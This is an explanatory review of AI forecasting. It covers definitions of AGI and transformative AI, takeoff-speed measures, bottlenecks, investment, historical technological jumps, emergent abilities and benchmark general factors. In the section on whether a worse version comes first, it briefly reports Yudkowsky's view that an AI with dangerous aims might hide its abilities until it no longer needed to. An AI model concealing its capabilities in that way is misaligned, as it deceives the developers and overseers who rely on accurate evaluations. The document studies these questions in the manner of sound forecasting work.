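# Could AI progress be rapid and broad, and which AI capabilities would transform power and wealth?

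## What would count as rapid, broad or transformative progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that otherwise require human intelligence, such as translating text, writing programs or planning routes. AI has improved quickly since the early 2010s, and researchers disagree about what happens next. It might improve at nearly every task at once within a short time, or one skill at a time over decades. The speed and breadth of progress affect how much warning governments, firms and the public would have before AI changes who holds wealth and power. People often mean different things by "fast" progress, so the terms need defining first.

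### How developers build AI today

The most capable systems are large language models, which are networks of many billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text. The network predicts each next fragment of the text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. Developers track the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

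Both stages consume compute, the computing power that developers use to train a model, run it and test research ideas. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, reports that models have improved along a remarkably consistent curve as compute and data grew by several factors of ten. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists ten other routes that researchers have proposed to advanced AI, including digital copies of human brains and programs that evolve by competition, but recent attention has mostly gone to scaling up existing methods.

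An agent is a model that its developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, so that it can work through many steps towards a goal. Researchers compare models and agents using benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a score. Benchmarks become less informative as models approach the top score. On MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects that appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that human experts reach. Later models bunched in the high 80s, and the test could hardly separate them. Scores may therefore level off only because the test has run out of hard questions. They may also rise steeply because the answers leaked into the training data.

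### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does one kind of thing well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can reason and learn across most domains. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, defined superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at all important tasks.

Dafoe pointed out that an AGI in this sense could reason about everything but less well than a human adult, and that a collection of narrow systems could be superhuman at many tasks without any general reasoning. He thought general reasoning and human-level ability would probably coincide in practice, because so many problems offer little data of their own and depend on knowledge from elsewhere. In 2018 he described all existing systems as narrow. That is no longer true, because single models now perform competently in coding, mathematics,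 medicine and general knowledge, though they remain much better at some tasks than at others.

Other writers set the bar for AGI differently. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work. A stricter standard requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided human cognition into ten domains and scored models on each. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

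The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task. The median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. The two questions sound so alike that the 69-year gap is hard to explain except as an effect of framing, which is a reason to distrust any single date.

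### Transformative AI

A system might fall well short of AGI and still upend a society, so some researchers define advanced AI by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reserved the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more concrete version, which AI could satisfy in any of these ways:

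- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives a change of that size.
- It could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human workers.
- It could itself be the technology that drives the change, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

This definition requires large consequences but not broad abilities. An AI could meet it by transforming a few sciences, even if it could do nothing else. Reorganising an industry or two would not be enough. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, later published *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* to distinguish its meaning from looser talk of a "fourth industrial revolution".

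Dafoe set a lower threshold than Karnofsky, defining transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Nuclear weapons changed relations between the great powers within a few years but left most people's work much as it was, so an AI capability with similar effects would meet Dafoe's definition and might well fail Karnofsky's. Dafoe conceded that a broader term could draw attention away from the largest effects, but he accepted this because large changes often start small. The first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes several levels of transformation instead of setting a single cut-off. Dafoe's definition is more useful when the concern is power as well as wealth, because a state can lose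 its security long before the world economy changes radically.

### Four claims inside "fast takeoff"

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. "Fast takeoff" usually combines claims about speed, continuity, breadth and locality, and a person can accept some of these and reject the rest.

Progress can be rapid in calendar time whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability makes no large jumps as long as compute, data and research effort increase gradually. This assumption doesn't specify how fast progress will be in calendar time. If AI systems begin to supply much of the research effort, that effort could grow very quickly, and capability could grow very quickly with it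 without breaking the assumption.

The argument against continuity that the DeepMind paper takes most seriously is that progress can jump when models cross a threshold. For example, prompting models to write out their reasoning step by step improved results only above a certain model size. But performance with written reasoning had been improving smoothly all along, and at that size it overtook performance without written reasoning, which was also rising. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is more cautious. It says that sudden, large and broad improvements in algorithms are rare, but that there is little data on them and they cannot be ruled out.

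Progress is broad in a weak sense if many abilities improve at the same time, and in a strong sense if they also cross their separate thresholds for usefulness at about the same time. The second condition is much harder to meet. AI could get better at hacking and at controlling robots in the same month, yet reach a useful standard in hacking years earlier.

Locality is about who gets the capability. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "concentrated take-off" for a rise that leaves one actor or group with far more powerful AI than anyone else, and distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The distinction is sensible because an explosion could advance several firms together if they started level and their ideas leaked, and one firm could pull far ahead without an explosion by buying most of the available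 compute.

### Yardsticks of speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), measured takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At growth of 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than any in modern experience.

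A fast takeoff would have precedents, relative to earlier growth. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of world output since prehistory for any doubling without an earlier one that took at most four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The industrial revolution had large effects but was a slow takeoff by this measure. That finding carries more weight than the two early doublings, because figures for the ancient economy are very rough.

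A calculation adapted from the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how smooth growth can be very fast. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year from a low base.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
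| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output grows at the same rate throughout, without any jumps, and in year 1 its contribution would be easy to miss in the national accounts. Four years later the economy is doubling annually. Total output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this world just qualifies as a slow takeoff. If AI output quadrupled each year, the curve would be equally smooth, but the takeoff would count as fast because the first one-year doubling would begin when total output had risen by only about half. Christiano's test therefore measures how steeply output rises and can't show whether it jumps. These growth rates depend heavily on the assumption of perfect replacement. Where AI still needs people or machines that it cannot replace, total output grows more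 slowly.

The word "slow" has caused much confusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* warns that a "slow" takeoff can still be fast. Another post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can also give opposite results for the same events. If a laboratory went from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few days and released nothing, takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure but would not yet have begun by Christiano's. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people put it to use, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

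Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI first improves its own software for some months while the physical world looks much the same, and then produces centuries of technological progress in months or less. On the slow view, AI must also automate physical work, including the production of its own hardware, before progress accelerates dramatically. Outsiders would see signs of this earlier, though the whole change would still take only years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks of AI expect neither, and think automated research would speed up progress modestly or merely keep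 it from stalling.

### Why breadth and speed matter together

Dafoe put the question of rapid and broad progress first in his agenda because much of the rest depended on it. If AI systems improve suddenly across a wide range of tasks, he argued, most transformative capabilities will arrive "at the same explosive moment", and much of the work on which kinds of AI come first will be unproductive. If AI instead develops gradually and unevenly, as technology usually has, some of these capabilities should arrive far ahead of others, and their order matters. One of his examples was whether AI that gives wise advice will come before AI that can launch a decisive first strike in cyberspace.

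The speed and breadth of AI progress can vary independently. If progress were rapid and broad, a government would face new weapons, mass unemployment and automated hacking within months of one another, and would have to rely on plans it had already made. If progress were rapid but narrow, the government would face one sudden shock, perhaps to the security of its computer networks, while its other institutions worked as before. Much would then depend on whether it had correctly predicted which field would be affected. Gradual and broad progress would put pressure on every ministry at once, but over enough years for laws, schools and armed forces to adjust. If progress were gradual and narrow, a government would face new capabilities one after another, with time to learn from each and some chance of influencing which came next.

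## What could make many capabilities arrive at once?

Self-improving AI is the best-known route to rapid and broad progress, but Dafoe's agenda listed several others, some of which overlap. Many tasks might depend on a single ability that AI still lacks, or improvements in several abilities might reinforce one another. A shortage of one ingredient might be all that holds back a field. Investment might surge. A model might also cost so much to train and so little to run that its owner could run millions of copies as soon as training ended. Some of these mechanisms would broaden what AI can do, while others would mainly make its abilities arrive faster or spread further.

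### Shared abilities and clusters

Dafoe's main example of a shared ability was deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of adjustable numbers. Image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing had seemed quite different problems until deep learning worked for all of them. He thought better transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another, might have a similar effect.

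Some researchers suspect that there is also a core faculty of general reasoning. As Dafoe described this view, an AI that generalised only as well as a four-year-old child could still learn new subjects very quickly, because it would combine that faculty with a computer's speed and memory and a library of specialised programs. A modest advance in reasoning could then quickly bring AI to expert level in many fields. Dafoe saw two ways this could be wrong. General reasoning might come in several varieties, with AI superhuman at some and poor at others. It might also be so hard to build that AI becomes superhuman at hacking, surveillance or even invention before it can reason generally.

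Abilities can also arrive together because each supplies something the others need. Dafoe imagined AI that understands language well enough to turn the internet's text into organised datasets on many subjects. AI would learn from those datasets how the subjects relate, which would improve transfer learning and, in turn, its grasp of language.

Developers have since built a similar loop, in which models produce their own training data through reinforcement learning. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this method, because a computer can quickly check the answers. But in biology, the feedback may have to come from slow, noisy or expensive experiments. The abilities that reinforce one another may therefore cluster around mathematics, software and AI research,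 with laboratory science and physical work some way behind.

### Bottlenecks and overhangs

Many technologies need several inputs at once, and a surplus of one cannot make up for the lack of another. Dafoe's example was powered flight, which seems to have required a good enough internal combustion engine. He expressed the idea in a formula:

progress = MIN(X, Y, Z)

Progress equals the smallest of three inputs, X, Y and Z. Dafoe did not say what the letters stand for, but they could be algorithms, compute and data. An input is 0 if it is missing and 1 if there is enough of it.

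| Situation | Algorithms (X) | Compute (Y) | Data (Z) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only algorithms are missing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Algorithms arrive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithms and compute are missing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Algorithms arrive but compute does not | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When only algorithms are missing, more compute or data achieves nothing, and the right algorithm takes progress from 0 to 1. Dafoe called this an "unjammed bottleneck". When algorithms and compute are both missing, the data is an overhang, meaning it already exists but nobody can use it yet. The two terms describe the same situation, where the bottleneck is the input that comes last and the overhang is an input that was waiting for it. Outsiders could miss the build-up because, as the bottom row of the table shows, researchers can solve one of their two remaining problems without changing the output.

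Under the formula, the scarcest input sets the level of progress, so progress jumps only when that input increases suddenly, as data can when a large training dataset arrives. If algorithms improve steadily from 0 to 1 over ten years while compute and data are plentiful, progress also takes ten years. A jump ends when the next-scarcest input becomes the limit. If algorithms stand at 2, data at 8 and compute at 10, a breakthrough that lifts algorithms to 20 raises progress only from 2 to 8. In practice, developers can often make up for a weaker algorithm with more compute, which the formula rules out. Real bottlenecks therefore limit progress less than the example suggests, and removing one causes a smaller jump.

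Dafoe named several possible overhangs in AI:

- A hardware overhang is a large pool of computers that developers could put to a new use after a breakthrough in algorithms. He also included poorly secured computers that a hostile actor could seize.
- An insight overhang consists of powerful, general improvements to algorithms that nobody has found yet.
- A data overhang is a body of information that AI cannot yet use. In 2018 his examples were digitised science textbooks and the internet.

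Since 2018, developers have used up much of that data overhang by training language models on the internet's text. This supports Dafoe's argument, because a single body of text covering almost every subject helped models improve at many subjects at once. But developers can exploit such a stock only once, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028.

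The potential hardware overhang has grown since 2018. Companies now have far more AI chips, so a much better algorithm could immediately run on more machines. Nobody can measure an insight overhang in advance, because that would require knowing the missing insights. Estimates of how suddenly AI could improve therefore depend partly on guesses about how much researchers have overlooked.

### A surge of investment

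Money buys compute, data and researchers, so a large increase in investment could relieve several bottlenecks together. Such an increase is under way. Chan and colleagues report that frontier AI companies are investing more, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 per cent of the total. That is more than information technology contributed at the height of the dot-com boom. In an economy of about $30 trillion, one percentage point is worth roughly $300 billion a year.

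Spending by individual companies has also climbed steeply. OpenAI's spending on compute grew from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* If it kept doubling every year, it would pass $400 billion by 2030. Investors would be unlikely to supply that much unless AI earned enough to justify it, so investment can drive rapid progress for some years but not indefinitely.

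A surge of investment also takes time to have its full effect, because companies have to make the chips and build the data centres. Investment is therefore a more plausible cause of a steep, broad rise than of an overnight jump. It would still add to any hardware overhang, since the chips would already be in place if somebody found a way to use them much better.

### Training once and running many copies

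Dafoe's last mechanism was a high ratio of development costs to running costs. If training a system takes an enormous amount of compute, the same machines can afterwards run thousands of copies of it. A company can copy a trained model as often as its computers allow, without the years of education that a country needs to produce more engineers.

Chan and colleagues estimated how large such a workforce could be. They counted tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI alone has enough compute for running models to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5×10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treated as one researcher's working day. The division is then simple:

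10^13 tokens a day ÷ 5×10^5 tokens per researcher-day = 2×10^7 researchers

This is about 20 million, whereas frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for their estimate of tokens per researcher-day being ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that a system as capable as an expert researcher would need no more compute to run than today's systems. That may be optimistic, because developers often improve results by letting a model write more before it answers. If an expert-level system needed 100 times as much compute for a day's work, the estimate would fall to 200,000, still far more than the thousands of researchers at frontier companies. The estimate also assumes that the company would use all this compute for research and stop serving its customers.

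Chan and colleagues based their method on an October 2025 calculation by Epoch AI, the result of which depends heavily on how tokens are converted to people. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. If people think at 380 words a minute, they get through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. A second method, based on how many tokens GPT-5 used on programming tasks that take a person an hour, gave between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older approach, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives only about 100,000.

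Epoch AI's figure covers only the tasks AI can already do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million people. Copying a model doesn't give it new abilities, so if it can do only nine of the ten steps in a job, a million copies still can't do the tenth. But if a model did become competent at most professional work, copying would let it enter many occupations at almost the same time. Epoch AI adds that millions of copies could pool what they learn on the job, which might quickly give them some of the abilities they lack.

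The effect would also differ greatly between occupations. Seven million digital workers would add less than 1% to the world's workforce, but they would outnumber the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts at the leading AI laboratories by about 700 to one. Copying AI workers could therefore transform AI research long before it supplied enough labour to transform the whole economy.

### How often has technology jumped?

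All of these mechanisms are possible in principle, but Dafoe acknowledged that technology has usually advanced gradually, unevenly and in many places at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for exceptions to this pattern. The researchers collected technologies that seemed likely to have advanced suddenly, chose measures such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and compared each new record with the earlier trend.

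AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600, and five years later a new machine raised it to 800. That would be 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity would be 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it covered at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record clearly departed from it.

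Across 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, from 63 separate events. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Twelve of the trends contained at least one such jump, and on average these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. Jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole, because the researchers deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain them.

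*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. In some other cases, the jump depended heavily on the choice of measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was some 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

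Several jumps occurred when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly the necessary distance of about 1,600 miles. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, travelled about four times as fast as the best liners. In Dafoe's formula, range was the bottleneck and speed was the overhang. Grace points out that people could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew. An unpowered projectile has to travel extremely fast to cover such a distance, so anyone who followed the steady improvement in rockets could have worked out how fast they would be once their range was long enough. A threshold can therefore produce an abrupt change that is still foreseeable if somebody is tracking the right quantity.

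The two AI trends in the study were smoother. Ratings of the best chess programs contained no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest also had no jump that large when AlexNet, the network that helped to start the deep learning boom, won in 2012. That trend was only two years old, though, so it is weak evidence. Jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. One of those jumps came from the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, which lost money for years. AI companies compete mainly on how useful their models are, so overall usefulness should rise more smoothly than a particular skill that nobody was trying to improve.

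The study gives little support to the idea of many capabilities arriving together. When one event produced jumps in several trends, those trends were closely related, such as two measures of a ship's size. But few of the trends involved a technology as general as AI, so the absence of broad jumps is not strong evidence that AI could not cause one. Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She presented this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress.

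In 2018, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing reason to think a large jump was more likely in AI than in other technologies, where it described such jumps as extremely rare. By 2020, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still fairly uncommon.

### Does a worse version come first?

Researchers who agree on the historical facts can still disagree about which past events AI resembles. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity unless people first learn to control it. Hanson expected something like the industrial revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways over many decades, with no single moment when the world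 industrialised. He also thought the first human-level AIs would be digital copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built a human-like AI, extra compute and the AI's own work would make it superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be gradual, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. His reasoning was that a slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself. If the machine is very valuable, the slightly worse version is valuable too, so if many firms are competing, one of them will probably build and sell the worse version first. AI should therefore change the economy considerably before anyone builds AI that can transform it.

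Yudkowsky replied that some inventions have no useful weaker version. A bomb either sets off a nuclear chain reaction or it doesn't, and the Wright brothers' predecessors did not fly most of the way. His main example was the human brain. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase had no great consequences, but the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft.

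Christiano thinks the example is weak evidence about AI because evolution was not selecting for scientific ability. A talent for technology hardly helps chimpanzees reproduce, so large and easy improvements in it could go unmade for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make useful systems and would quickly exploit such improvements. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected humans for science either. It had favoured brains that were good at chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, and those brains turned out to be able to build nuclear power stations. This is good evidence that training on a narrow set of tasks can produce very broad ability, but weaker evidence that such ability would surprise AI developers, because they continually test their models on tasks outside the training data.

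Christiano's argument also concerns the order of events, not the time between them. As a rough illustration, Alexander notes that humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution since the Cambrian period. That fraction of the time since AI research began in 1955 is about one year. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and it can't be used to forecast anything, but a weaker AI system that arrived one year before a stronger one would give governments very little time to react.

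A weaker version might also have little visible effect. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep many useful systems off the market, and has suggested that AI could destroy the world before ordinary people can buy a self-driving car. He adds that an AI with dangerous aims might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. In either case, economic statistics could look normal while AI advanced steadily.

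The two also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky sees it as a sudden break with earlier programs. Christiano thinks the break happened because few people were working on Go programs and nobody had filled in the intermediate steps. He expected far fewer such surprises once AI attracted hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars.

Investment has now reached that range, and much of what has happened since fits his account. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks lasting seconds, and that they can now complete some that take experts hours or days. Companies released many intermediate versions, and people found uses for them. But this progress took only about three years, and most laws and institutions take much longer to change.

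Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, because both expected steady growth until the point where Yudkowsky expects disaster. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky thought an AI victory by 2025 was somewhat more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores. This slightly favours Yudkowsky, but the early result doesn't necessarily mean that progress was sudden, and AI had reached silver-medal standard the year before.

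### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same disagreement took a new form with language models. Their pretraining loss had fallen smoothly as they grew, yet some of their skills seemed to appear suddenly. In a comment that Alexander quotes, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that researchers can't tell from a particular loss which tasks a model will be able to do. OpenAI could forecast that larger models would predict text better, but not that GPT-3 would become useful at a certain size.

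*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected dozens of examples of what it called emergent abilities. These were abilities that smaller models lacked and larger models had, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of short sums, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply.

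In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model receives credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is correct. If it has the same independent chance of getting each digit right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that chance raised to the tenth power.

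| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves at every step, but its test score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's progress in arithmetic looked smooth. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

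This explained many of the curves, but the jumps still matter. A payment with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong line may not run. For tasks like these, users care about the all-or-nothing score. Smooth underlying improvement does give researchers a better chance of predicting the jumps.

Later work partly supports both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and tracked their test scores against pretraining loss. On some tests, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, whatever their size. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit, so the scoring method cannot explain every threshold. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) compared about 100 public models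 and found that they could predict several supposedly emergent abilities from the results of weaker models.

The thresholds also differed greatly between tasks. In the examples that Wei and colleagues collected, GPT-3 became able to do short sums at about 2×10^22 training operations. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no model beat guessing until Google's PaLM, which used more than 100 times as much computation. Other abilities suddenly emerged together. The largest version of GPT-3 was the first of its versions to do clearly better than guessing on MMLU's many subjects taken together, and the largest version of PaLM was the first to succeed on a number of other tests.

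## Does AI have one general ability or many separate skills?

A breakthrough in one field will spread to others only if the abilities involved depend on one another. Researchers have looked for such links by comparing many models' scores on many tests, and by training a single model in one subject and checking what else improves.

### How a capabilities index works

A single test covers a limited range of difficulty, and few models take every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to put incomplete results on one scale. Suppose one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another has taken tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show which model is better, and that comparison helps to show whether test 1 or test 3 is harder. The formula is:

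score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α measures how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, GPT-4 would score 17 per cent and GPT-5 93 per cent.

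A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores match the actual ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Only the differences between models' capability numbers are meaningful, not the numbers themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method but sets its units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

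The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is untrue. The formula still works fairly well, explaining an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But the errors followed a pattern. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse on a test that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index even if it excels in its own field.

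### The general factor

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this pattern with a "general factor", a hidden quantity that would account for much of the correlation between scores.

AI models show the same pattern. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank in other categories almost as well as in the same category.

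Estimates of how much a single factor explains vary widely. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) put it at 66 per cent of the variance in scores on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten tests, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent for 19 models on five. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives only about half, for a larger and more varied set of recent benchmarks. The studies use different methods, and scores on a few similar tests will have more in common than scores on a varied set. Ryan Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors instead of one, roughly matching comprehension, reasoning and text prediction.

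The general factor may also partly measure a model's age or size. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 versions of recent models that had scores on each of 12 benchmarks. The first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the tests shared. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and when Zhu removed the effect of release date, the share fell to 59.6 per cent, though the sample was too small to be sure that the drop was real. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that, in an older group of models, the average correlation between tests dropped from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for each model's size.

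The variation left after the first factor is small but has some structure. A researcher at Epoch AI found that the second component in its data seemed to combine skill at long computer tasks with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the second component explained 7 per cent of the variance and separated school arithmetic and short programs from harder science and mathematics. Zhu found no second factor strong enough to pass the usual statistical test, but a three-factor model predicted scores on tests of paid work slightly better than a simple average did, explaining 81 per cent of the variance instead of 77 per cent.

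### Why a shared factor does not prove transfer

These correlations do not show that training a model in one skill improves another. Suppose three companies have budgets of 2, 4 and 6, and each spends half on mathematics and half on law. Suppose also that each unit of money adds ten points only in the subject it is spent on. The companies' models would then score 10, 20 and 30 in both subjects, and one factor would explain all the differences between the models' scores. Yet if the third company spent its whole budget on mathematics, its model would score 60 in mathematics and 0 in law.

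AI models may be improving at many skills at once because customers want those skills and developers work on each of them. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation. Under the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

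Epoch AI thinks Claude's profile in 2025 slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude has since become very good at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries is better evidence, since they would have less reason to buy such tasks if general training were enough. But they might buy them and still benefit from a lot of transfer between skills.

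If the deep explanation is right, one breakthrough could improve AI in nearly every field. If the contingent explanation is right, a breakthrough in one field may not improve AI in others, and AI can improve broadly only while developers have the money and data to work on each skill.

### Does training in mathematics help with other work?

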